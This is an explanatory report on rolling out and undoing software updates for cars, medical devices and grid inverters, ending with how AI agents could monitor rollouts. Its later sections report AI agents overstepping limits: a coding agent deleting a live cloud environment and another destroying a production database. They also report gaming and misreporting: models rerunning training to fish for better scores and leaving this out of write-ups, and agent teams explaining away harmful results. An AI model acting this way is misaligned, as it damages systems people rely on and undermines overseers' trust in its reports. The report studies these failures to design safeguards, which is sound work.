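A random trial group would probably have missed this fault unless it was very large, because long descents are as rare in a random group as in the whole fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that one car-day in 20,000 across the fleet includes such a descent in the affected mode, compared with one in 200 in a mountain region, and that the brakes fail every time. By the 3/p rule, a trial of 500 randomly chosen cars would then need 60,000 car-days, or 120 days. A trial of 500 cars from the mountain region would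 need little more than a day.

A maker that knew about the danger could find the fault with a single test drive on a long hill, but it is hard to guess beforehand that hills matter to a camera fix. Including cars from places with steep roads, extreme cold or poor mobile coverage can reveal some faults that nobody thought to test for. The maker also needs a random group, because the fault rate among mountain cars is a poor guide to the rate in the whole fleet.

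### A separate limit for power grids

Unlike brake failures, which are separate dangers, failures of grid equipment add up because every machine helps keep the same grid stable. Solar panels feed the grid through inverters, which turn the panels' direct current into alternating current. If enough inverters switch off at once, the grid's frequency falls and people without solar panels can also lose power. The combined output of the inverters that could fail together therefore has to stay below what the grid's reserve can replace, even if the update did well in tests.

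Grid operators in continental Europe size their fastest reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, called the reference incident. Experience has shown this to be enough, according to the *Explanatory Note for FCR Dimensioning* from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The reserve must also be able to absorb a sudden surplus of 3,000 megawatts, according to a document published by the Italian energy regulator, ARERA (2025). A consultation response published by ENTSO-E (2023) indicates that a newer method allows the reserve to be larger but not smaller.

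Those 3,000 megawatts equal the full output of 600,000 home inverters at 5 kilowatts each. A safe batch would be much smaller, because a power station might fail on the same afternoon or another maker might be updating its own inverters.

A report by the consultancy DNV reached a similar figure for cyberattacks. According to Colaluce (2025) in *The solar industry warns*, the report found that an attacker who compromised 3 gigawatts of solar capacity could cause serious trouble across the grid. A faulty update that switched off the same capacity would cause the same loss of power. In *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability*, SolarPower Europe, the trade association that commissioned the report, calls for limits on remote access to inverters.

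Updating in small batches protects the grid only if a fault appears before the next batch. A fault might stay hidden until the grid's frequency drops, as the wrong setting at the Hornsdale battery did. Inverters updated weeks apart would then all fail in the same second. The limit therefore has to apply to every inverter running the new version, not just those updated that night. A maker could keep the rest on the old version until the new one has worked correctly during a real disturbance or a realistic simulation of one.

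Such a fleet can change quickly. In one day in 2015, the inverter maker Enphase and the utility Hawaiian Electric reprogrammed some 800,000 microinverters, small units attached to individual solar panels, on the island of Oahu. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In One Day, 800,000 Microinverters Remotely Retrofitted on Oahu*, the microinverters made up about 60 per cent of the island's distributed solar capacity. They could deliver up to 140 megawatts, nearly as much as the state's largest conventional power plant.

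The old settings were themselves dangerous because they made the inverters shut down at the first sign of abnormal voltage or frequency. A small disturbance could have disconnected many of them just when the grid needed power. The new settings kept them running through such disturbances. Enphase said the remote update saved tens of millions of dollars in technician visits.

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) attributes the success to Enphase's communications system and notes that the job would have been harder in a market without one dominant maker. But with one dominant maker, a mistake in the new settings could have affected most of the island's rooftop solar at once. A few days of normal operation would have revealed little about the settings, because they matter only when something goes wrong on the grid.

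### What an agent could improve

An agent could help choose the trial group by comparing what an update changes with its stated purpose, then looking for cars whose use would test those changes. Volvo's recall covered cars with a particular version of the brake control software, which had arrived with a fix for cameras. An agent that noticed this could have asked for a trial with demanding braking, though it might still not have thought of a long descent without touching the pedals.

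Reading complaints is another promising use for agents. Volvo took 29 days to reproduce the fault after the first report. An agent might have done so sooner by linking a few differently worded complaints about the brake pedal and noticing that all the cars were going downhill.

Some evidence suggests that reading text finds different faults from measurement. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, compared a language model's judgements with automatic checks on 60 test cases from a marketing chatbot. Their agreement was 0.13, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The model flagged poor answers that the checks had passed, while the checks found slow responses and requests sent to the wrong part of the system, which the text didn't show. This supports using agents to read complaints about cars as well as taking measurements, though one small test of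 a chatbot can't establish how well agents do this.

An agent that searches hundreds of measures will also find alarming differences that are due to chance. Correcting for this makes real faults harder to detect. In a simulation of an online experiment, a simple correction for just three measures lowered the detection rate from 78.5 to 65.4 per cent. The maker can avoid much of this loss by choosing the main measures of safety before the trial. It can then treat anything else the agent finds as a lead to check against new data.

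### What missing data cannot tell anyone

If 100 of the 5,000 cars in a trial stop sending data, the update may have disabled anywhere from none to all of them, a failure rate of 0 to 2 per cent. A comparison group helps. If only 40 of 5,000 similar cars on the old version stopped sending data, the update probably caused about 60 of the 100 losses. But the comparison doesn't identify those 60 cars or show whether they can still brake. To find out, someone has to reach the cars or find another source of information about them.

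Makers can reduce the problem by measuring success as well as failure. Netflix counts how often a title starts playing, because it records waiting times only when playback works. A carmaker could likewise count completed journeys. Meta's checks can include a rule for what to do when data is missing, and the company flags checks without one. For a brake update, the cautious rule would be to stop widening the rollout until the maker has accounted for the cars that sent no data.

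Trial data can also lack details needed to judge safety. Salako and Muhammad studied software that decides whether a driverless car should intervene to prevent a crash. It can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. If the log records only that the software failed, and not which way, even an assessor who is trying to be cautious may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. When the car brakes and no crash follows, the log doesn't show whether it would have crashed without braking. An agent could simulate what would have happened, but the result would depend on the simulation's assumptions about other drivers.

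Some gaps in a trial don't show up in its results. If no car in the trial coasted down a long hill, the telemetry contains no data on braking in those conditions, and an agent would help most by reporting that the trial never tested them.

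## When a bad update can be undone

Because a trial can miss a fault, a maker also needs a way to undo an update that machines in use have already installed. In the simplest kind of rollback, the device detects that the new software has failed and returns to the old copy without a decision from the maker. This works well when the new software crashes, but much less well when it keeps running and does the wrong thing. Sometimes the old version is also no longer safe to run.

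### How a device returns to its old software

MCUboot is an open-source bootloader, the small program that runs first when a device powers up. MCUboot's *Boot Loader* describes a trial start, which works like this:

1. The device stores the new software alongside the old and restarts.
2. The bootloader swaps the two copies and starts the new one.
3. The new software checks that it is working and, if so, writes an "OK" mark to storage. The bootloader then keeps using it.
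4. If the bootloader finds no mark at the next restart, it swaps the copies back and starts the old software.

New software that crashes during start-up never writes the mark confirming that it works, so the device returns to the previous version without anyone having to diagnose the fault. The swap between versions can also survive a power cut, according to Trusted Firmware, an open-source project that uses the MCUboot bootloader.

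Returning to the earlier software depends on a restart, and frozen software may never restart by itself. A watchdog timer solves this by forcing a restart unless the software keeps resetting the timer. In the cosmic-ray detector electronics described in *Design and implementation of the AMIGA embedded system for data acquisition* (2021), the software has to reset the timer at least once every 60 seconds, or a factory copy takes over. The routines that reset it start late in start-up, so the factory copy also takes over if the software gets only halfway. Ten minutes after the factory copy starts, the device tries the newer software again. That helps if the problem was temporary, but permanently faulty software would keep the device switching back and forth. A detector can tolerate this better than an insulin pump can, as Tandem's restarting app showed.

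A watchdog detects when software has stopped, but not when it is producing wrong results. A better health check tests whether the device can do its job. A brake controller, for example, could confirm that it receives plausible wheel speeds and can exchange messages with neighbouring controllers before it marks the update as good. Even this check would probably have missed the Hornsdale battery's weak droop setting and Volvo's brake fault, which appeared only in unusual conditions. Waiting longer before marking the update as good catches more faults, but if the driver switches the car off in the meantime, the car will go back to the old version even though nothing is wrong.

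Keeping two copies of the software doubles the storage a device needs, which *Patchlings* (2026) describes as impractical for the smallest control units in cars. Overwriting the only copy takes the least storage, but a power cut during the update can ruin it. A compromise is to keep a small recovery program that can fetch the software again. *Advancing Control Electronics for Next-Generation Astronomical Fiber Robotic Positioners* (2026) describes a bootloader of this kind for about 1,500 circuit boards in a telescope instrument. If the stored software doesn't match its checksum, the bootloader doesn't start it and waits for a new copy. That delay is acceptable in a telescope, but a steering controller can't steer while it waits. The checksum also detects only damaged files, so a faulty program that arrived intact would still run.

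### Control units that must change together

If a car's braking and steering units need matching software versions, an update must change both or neither. Uptane, an open standard for secure software updates in vehicles, leaves this problem outside its scope because a single broken unit can prevent any guarantee of that result. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* still describes some options. The car can report a failed installation so that the manufacturer can send the owner to a dealer, or it can retry up to a set limit.

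A stronger method, called two-phase commit, requires every unit to have room for a second copy of its software. One unit, usually the gateway that links the car's internal networks, coordinates the update. In the first phase, it sends the other units a command to prepare the new software without starting it. In the second, it sends the command to switch, but only if all of them have confirmed that they are ready. Otherwise, they all keep the old version. The method fails if an attacker controls the gateway or the gateway breaks down permanently partway through.

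Automatic rollback can undo this coordination. If all the units switch and the steering unit's watchdog returns it to its old version an hour later, the car has a combination of versions that perhaps nobody has tested, and the coordinator has to bring the other units back too. *IoTRepair* (2020), a system for handling faults in connected household devices, guards against a similar problem by not starting a rollback if any device it needs to change is faulty, because a partial rollback could leave the home in an invalid state.

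The maker can also lose track of what software a car is running. Suppose a car confirms version 1 of its braking and steering software, receives version 2 of both, and then stops reporting. Each unit could be running version 1 or version 2. If version 3 of the steering software conflicts with version 1 of the braking software, the maker should hold version 3 back until the car reports again. An AI agent planning a rollback needs the same rule, since it can't work out how to undo an update safely without knowing which versions are installed.

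### What the old copy can't restore

A device has to start before it can restore its previous software, and it also has to connect if the command comes from the maker. Computers that crashed after CrowdStrike's update often couldn't do this, and Jeep's fix needed good mobile coverage. The previous software may also be gone. Android phones with two partitions keep the previous system after an update, but some later erase it or reuse the space, according to *Secure User-friendly Blockchain Modular Wallet Design Using Android & OP-TEE* (2025).

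Rolling back an update can be dangerous if the old software misreads data stored by the new version. For example, new insulin pump software might record doses in hundredths of a unit, where the old version used tenths. The new version would store a dose of 0.25 units as 25. After a rollback, the old version would read 25 as 2.5 units, ten times the correct amount.

The maker could prevent this by saving the old data before the update and restoring it with the old software. But that would also erase the pump's record of the insulin it has delivered since the update. Some of that insulin is still working in the patient's body, and without the record the pump could give too much. A safe rollback therefore restores the patient's settings in the old format but keeps the record of recent doses. Similarly, if technicians realigned a car's sensors to suit the new software, the old version may give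 wrong distances until a garage realigns them.

A rollback can't make up for a missed insulin dose or recharge an implant's battery, so it helps less the longer a fault goes undetected.

### Why a device may refuse its old software

Security engineers often want to make rollback harder because old versions still carry the maker's genuine signature. If a device accepts an old version, an attacker can reinstall it and exploit a flaw the maker has already fixed.

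Uptane blocks rollback by default. A car rejects a list of available software if the list's version number is lower than that of the last list it accepted. Each piece of software also carries a number called a release counter, and the car rejects software whose counter is lower than its predecessor's.

The counter doesn't have to rise with every release. In Trusted Firmware's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, it rises only when a release fixes a security flaw. For example:

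| Version | Change | Counter | Earlier versions the device will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Starting point | 3 | None in this example |
| 6 | New feature | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | Security fix | 4 | None |

A device running version 6 can go back to version 5. But if version 7 fixes a security flaw and raises the device's stored counter, the device will refuse version 6 because that version has a lower counter. This stops attackers from reinstalling the flawed software, but it also blocks the quickest remedy if version 7 turns out to interfere with the brakes. Under Uptane, the maker can still authorise version 6 by signing it again with a higher counter, but this reopens the security flaw. The maker can avoid this by preparing a fallback before the release, consisting of version 6 with only the security fix added. The device must also wait until version 7 has passed its trial start before raising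 its stored counter. Otherwise the bootloader would refuse the copy of version 6 it needs to fall back on.

Raising the counter on old software requires offline keys, which the maker keeps off the network. Uptane lets these keys stay offline by dividing signing between two servers. The Image repository uses offline keys to certify all genuine software. The Director repository uses online keys and automatically selects what each car should install. A car's main control unit installs software only if the signed records from both repositories match. Uptane (2017) presented this design as a way to tailor updates to each vehicle on demand and still withstand a break-in at the server, since earlier systems could do only one of the two.

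With this split, someone who breaks into the Director can't make the main unit accept malicious software. Small control units that can check only one signature are less protected. They rely on the Director alone, so someone who steals its key could install any software on them.

Much of Uptane's design comes from The Update Framework (TUF), which many kinds of software use. Each repository divides signing among four roles. The Targets role authenticates the content of the software, the Snapshot role records which versions belong together, and the Timestamp role shows whether anything is new. The Root role can replace the other roles' keys if they are stolen. A maker can also require several keys for one role, such as any two out of four, so that a thief with only one key can't sign for that role.

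Under this design, a sensible limit would be to let an AI agent help run the Director, whose decisions are already automated, without giving it access to the offline keys. The agent could then return cars to an earlier version with the same counter, but people would have to approve a return to a version with known security flaws. Uptane also recommends letting the Director's automated processes read and add records but not change or delete existing ones, which would stop an agent from altering the records of its own decisions.

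### How Airbus went back safely

On 30 October 2025, the nose of an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost a little altitude, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. Airbus found a weakness in one type of elevator and aileron computer, which controls surfaces on the tail and wings. A solar flare could make the computer malfunction if it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. EASA, the European aviation regulator, attributes the weakness to a software update, and earlier versions were not affected.

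On 28 November Airbus told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight, and EASA made this compulsory. Under Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), a technician identifies the version on both of the aircraft's computers, loads the old software onto the first, and checks that it has the right part number before doing the same on the second. Where technicians couldn't load software on board, they replaced the computers. The work took about three hours, and an aircraft away from a suitable base could make up to three flights without passengers to reach one.

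About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and Airbus (2025) reported on 1 December that fewer than 100 still needed the work. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft in the United States, but only about 550 of them might need a change. Finding the cause took four weeks. Most of the fleet then went back to the earlier software in about three days.

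Even this rollback may have removed an improvement from some aircraft, because airlines had installed L104 in support of an Airbus safety programme. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, required airlines to amend the flight manuals of the affected aircraft. It also accepted other computers as alternatives to L103+ and kept the ban on reinstalling L104.

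### How Knight Capital made its losses worse

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had the opposite experience on 1 August 2012. An order by the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, explains why (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

Knight was adding new code to the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, which had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades. That change left Power Peg unable to stop when it should, but Knight didn't test for this.

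The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, flagged orders reached that server and started Power Peg, which kept sending trades long after the orders were complete. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

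In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million. The SEC found that removing the new code made the problem worse, but didn't estimate how much of the loss the removal caused.

Airbus and Knight both went back to earlier software. Airbus's old version still suited the rest of the aircraft, and technicians installed it on the ground and checked each computer. Knight's old software had been harmless only as long as no order carried the flag. By 1 August orders did carry it, and staff altered the servers while the servers were still trading. Disconnecting them from the market would have kept new trades from adding to the losses, but Knight had no procedure for halting the system and no guidance on when to disconnect it.

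From about 8:01 am, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, and nobody acted on them. An AI agent that read every email might have raised the alarm before the market opened. But if it had followed the usual advice to undo the latest change, it could easily have made the same mistake as the staff. A fixed rule comparing the orders entering the system with those leaving it would have given a more dependable reason to stop.

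### Keeping a certified identity during a trial

Rollback also complicates certification, because a regulator or operator needs to know that the machine is still the one that passed inspection. Some systems identify a machine with a hash, a code calculated from a description of its software. If the description includes version numbers, the hash changes when a trial of an update begins and again when it ends, and the machine may need new certification each time.

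In *ICAN-DEPLOY*, Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026) propose a way round this for robots controlled by language models. Their hash covers the robot's policies and the names of its abilities, such as "grasp" and "place", but not the version of each ability. The system records the trial version separately from the active one. If the trial succeeds, the system makes the trial version active in a single step, and if it fails, the system deletes the trial entry. They estimate that without this design, a million self-driving vehicles with one trial each per week would go through about a million changes of identity a week, and certification databases and insurers would have to track them all.

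Qin and colleagues ran 100 trial updates on a simulated robot arm, and the hash never changed. When they included version numbers in the hash, every update produced three different hashes. In 50 runs, they also crashed the program that supplied the trial's measurements, and the system returned to the old version every time. Without the code that triggers a rollback after an error, the trial version stayed active in all 50 runs.

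The hash stays the same because of what the designers left out of it, as they acknowledge. It doesn't show whether behaviour has changed, so a new version of "grasp" could squeeze much harder under the same identity. A regulator would need separate evidence that each new version is safe. The crash test is more useful for deciding how to use AI agents, because an agent that monitors a trial can crash too. But undoing an update in the simulation only meant clearing an entry in memory, which is much easier than restoring a car's brake software.

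### Safe states for different machines

If a device can't return to a good version after a failed update, it needs to enter a safe state. Vehicle rules in many countries require one or the other. Which state is safe depends on what the machine is doing.

| Machine | Response that usually limits harm | How that response can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Parked car | Stay parked | The owner may need it in an emergency |
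| Moving car | Keep steering and brakes working, slow down and stop away from traffic | A sudden stop in a traffic lane can cause a crash |
| Insulin pump | Sound an alarm and deliver a fixed background dose that a clinician has set | The fixed dose may be wrong after a meal or during exercise |
| Pacemaker | Pace the heart with simple, fixed settings | The settings may not suit the patient |
| Solar inverter | Disconnect from the grid | Many disconnecting together can destabilise the grid |

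Uptane discusses whether governments might one day override vehicles remotely, and what would happen if the car were moving. The driver might be able to pull over or slow down gradually, or the car might stop wherever it was. Uptane leaves this question to other standards groups.

Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers show that a safe state can be dangerous. Their Safety Mode provides backup pacing that doctors can't adjust, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Boston Scientific pacemakers linked to two deaths subject of FDA safety alert* (2024). Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers* explains that the mode starts if battery trouble makes the device reset three times within 48 hours, and that the patient then needs a replacement pacemaker. The FDA (2024) warned that a pacemaker in this mode might fail to regulate the heart properly.

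Most activations happened during check-ups, when staff read data from the pacemaker, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA and Boston Scientific issue urgent alert about pacemaker failures*. An AI agent that asked for more frequent readings to monitor a weak battery could therefore make the failure more likely.

Boston Scientific has since provided a software update that clinics install during office visits. It reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. According to the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* (2026), as of 18 March 2026 the company had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the issue and was developing a further update. A device should need much stronger evidence to enter a safe state it can't leave than to enter one that it or a doctor can reverse.

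A safe state for inverters also has to stay within the grid's reserve capacity. If an agent disconnected a million inverters at once to protect the grid from a suspected fault, it could cause the sudden loss of power it was trying to prevent. It would have to disconnect and reconnect them in batches.

### What an agent can stop or reverse by itself

Pausing a rollout is the best action to automate, because it doesn't change the software on any machine. An agent can pause on weak evidence if someone reviews the decision promptly. But it should pause between cars' updates, because interrupting an update partway through one car could leave its control units with mismatched software versions.

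A device should also return automatically to the old copy of its software after a failed start, but this doesn't need an agent. The bootloader and watchdog can handle it with fixed rules, which engineers can test by cutting the power at every stage of an installation.

Rolling back a whole fleet needs its own test. The test has to start with machines that have run the new version for a while, because a new device won't reveal problems with converted data or lost settings. Before widening the rollout, a maker could return part of the trial group to the old version and check that those machines still work with the systems around them. If they do, the maker could let an agent start the same rollback later, for parked cars whose versions are known and whose control units can all revert together. Unless the bad update is too dangerous to leave in place that long, the rollback should also go out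 in stages, since a hidden problem with the old version would otherwise reach every car at once.

*Governed Capability Evolution* describes a partial rollback, which removes a new version from active use but keeps it running in a simulator or in shadow mode. Engineers can then study the fault without exposing anyone to it. The paper's system triggers rollbacks using fixed thresholds rather than a learned model, so that people can inspect the reasons afterwards.

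An agent could put a device into a safe state by disabling a minor function within tested limits, but it shouldn't be able to remotely stop a moving car or put a pacemaker into permanent backup mode. The device has better information about its immediate situation, and its response has to work without a network connection.

The maker also needs to be able to stop a rollout with the agent switched off. After the Knight case, an SEC official advised brokers to ask of every component "what would happen if the component malfunctions", and the same question applies to an agent. The agent may depend on the same cloud service or network as the update system, so both could fail together. Staff need a separate way to halt installations and a written rule for when to use it. They can rehearse by switching the agent off during a test rollout of deliberately faulty software. Rollouts should also pause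 automatically if the agent's reports stop arriving, because otherwise staff couldn't tell a crashed agent from one that had found nothing wrong.

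## How AI agents have used authority over live systems

Companies have already given AI agents authority over websites and cloud services, and some of the resulting failures are public. The failures described here show how an agent can end up with more power than anyone meant to give it, though none involved a fleet of cars, medical devices or grid equipment. Experiments from 2026 give some idea of how often agents finish a job properly without help.

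### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on Amazon's cloud services, failed in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that one of Amazon's own AI agents had contributed to it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the cloud resources it was working on.

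Several employees also described a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blames user error. It says that a misconfigured role (a set of permissions attached to an account) caused the interruption, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. Only one service in one of 39 regions failed, and no customer asked about it. Amazon also calls the report that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier told the Financial Times that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if something did break but no AWS service went down.

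Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* quotes The Verge as reporting that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it can put a change into effect. By default it also asks for authorisation before it acts. But AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. In this case the engineer had what Amazon called "broader permissions than expected" and could change the live system without a second person's approval, so Kiro could too.

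The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, whether a person or an AI agent chose the deletion. But a human engineer with the same access might never have deleted a live environment to solve the problem, and Amazon's explanation doesn't address that possibility. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no error rates with or without them. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

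The disagreement also makes such incidents hard to count. The description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives both sides, but an automatic classification on the same page lists AI as the main cause. A count based on these classifications would include this outage as an AI failure, unlike a count based on company statements.

Inherited permissions would be more dangerous in a vehicle update pipeline. A release engineer's account might be able to sign packages, edit test thresholds and choose which cars receive an update. An agent working under that account could do all of this, even if the engineer only asked it to tidy a configuration file. The agent needs its own account, with access only to what the task requires.

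### Outdated advice and a missing record

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. One kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts for six hours, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for a meeting about the outages described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

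Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says its systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. The deleted line doesn't settle the dispute, because an early draft can be wrong, and outsiders can't check Amazon's count.

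Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, describes a rule that senior engineers must approve juniors' code changes. That may explain part of the disagreement, because such a rule is not formally about AI.

According to Amazon, the agent had the lowest degree of authority, giving advice that a person then acted on. A carmaker's internal documents go out of date too. An agent that read an old compatibility list could recommend firmware for a controller that the carmaker has since replaced, and an engineer in a hurry might send it. The pipeline can guard against this by checking each car's hardware and rejecting any package that doesn't match.

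In another case from early 2026, a wrong record caused more damage, and the facts are undisputed. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website when the agent began destroying the live site, including a database with years of course material. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) traces this to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete.

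AWS helped Grigorev recover the data. He wrote that he had let the agent both make and carry out the changes, which removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. Claude Code can be set to ask before acting, but some programmers let it decide more by itself to save time.

The agent's clean-up made sense given what its records showed. A carmaker's fleet records can contain the same kind of mistake. If they wrongly list 2,000 cars as scrapped test vehicles, an agent tidying the database might cancel those cars' access to security updates. A limit on how many machines one command can affect would catch the larger mistakes of this kind.

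### Measured performance

Incidents don't show how often agents get things right. Some of the best figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, which estimates how often coding agents finish the company's own research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

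| Task | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Work that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | Not given | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | Not given | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise since March may not reflect ability alone.

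Monitoring a training run is similar to monitoring a trial group, since both involve following measurements over time and noticing problems. Writing code that serves users is closer to writing software for machines in use. The gap between the success rates, 79 and 25 per cent, therefore supports letting agents watch a rollout before they change anything. But at 79 per cent, an agent that monitored 20 rollouts would get about four wrong or need help with them. A success rate also doesn't separate missed faults from false alarms, which have very different consequences in a braking system.

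According to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a Help Net Security article on an earlier OpenAI report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. An agent managing an update rollout overnight may have nobody available to help.

Agents' reports on their own work are another problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method that would match the improvement human researchers had achieved in a recent paper the models had never seen. Sol reached 15 per cent of that improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 made no real improvement.

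Both models overstated what they had achieved. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

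The 15 per cent has little bearing on releases, because inventing a training method is much harder than deciding whether an update passed its tests, but the reruns matter more. Suppose a timing-dependent fault makes an update fail a test four times out of five. An agent that runs the test once has a 20 per cent chance of reporting a pass. If it runs the test five times and reports the best result, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. The pipeline should therefore record every run in a log the agent can't edit, and the approval gate should count all of them.

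Newer models also fall short in ordinary work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. No agent in these studies had to release software to machines in use. Google's nightly tests on recent outages come closer to that job, but they cover online services.

### Why a team of agents can be less careful than one

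A manufacturer might use one agent to build an update, another to test it and a third to watch the rollout. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) examined whether such a team is as careful as a single agent running on the same model.

In one experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had the records of 400 patients, and the researchers scored the program on another 100, of whom 28 had sepsis. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Meeting the 95 per cent goal required treating at least 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis, which would bring the average to at least $1,445. No program could meet both goals, so the agents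 had to choose between safety and cost.

In one version, a single agent did all the work. In the other, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that couldn't message each other. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for each of two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A maker therefore can't assume that a model that is careful alone will be careful in a team, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

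The transcripts suggest an explanation. Agents in a team were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer harmful results. When they did find one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when people do it.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways to make teams more careful. The table compares some of them with the ordinary team on the sepsis task, across models. The last column gives the share of each gain that disappears after controlling for whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

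| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share that testing, discovery and fixing account for |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with one agent in charge of safety | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both a safety lead and a specification | 32 | 62% |

One of the eight coding agents was the safety lead, which was responsible for the whole system's safety and had the authority to change any file. The specification hardly affected how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made each agent choose more cautiously within its own part. Only the combination of the safety lead and the specification worked reliably across models. The gain from a group chat may have been due to chance, and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the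 reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

All the models came from Anthropic, and another language model classified the behaviour in the transcripts. On the news task, diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. The tasks also forced a conflict between safety and cost, which many updates don't involve. Still, the teams neglected whole-system testing, and most of the faulty updates with detailed public records caused damage through a combination of parts. A maker with several agents in its pipeline would have good reason to make one of them responsible for testing the complete vehicle. That agent would need the power to block a release, but not necessarily to rewrite other agents' work.

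### How an agent could mishandle a rollout

An agent may treat a lack of reported problems as evidence that there are none. In the sepsis experiment, some teams found no harm because nobody had looked for it. A rollout agent could make the same mistake if a trial produces no fault reports because the cars most affected by the update have stopped sending data or the program that collects faults has crashed. "No problems found" should count as a pass only if the agent also lists which cars sent data, on which software version and after how many journeys. An approval gate can check that list with a fixed rule.

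An agent with a deadline may also dismiss fault reports too readily. Suppose a maker stops a rollout if more than 1 per cent of the trial cars report a fault. In a trial of 5,000 cars, 60 do, which is 1.2 per cent. An agent that must finish the rollout by Friday and also sorts the fault reports might attribute 15 of them to weak batteries or driver error. The rate would then fall to 0.9 per cent and the rollout would continue. Each of the 15 judgements could look reasonable by itself. The maker can avoid this by counting every report until someone shows that it is unrelated to the update, and by having a person or program with no deadline sort the reports.

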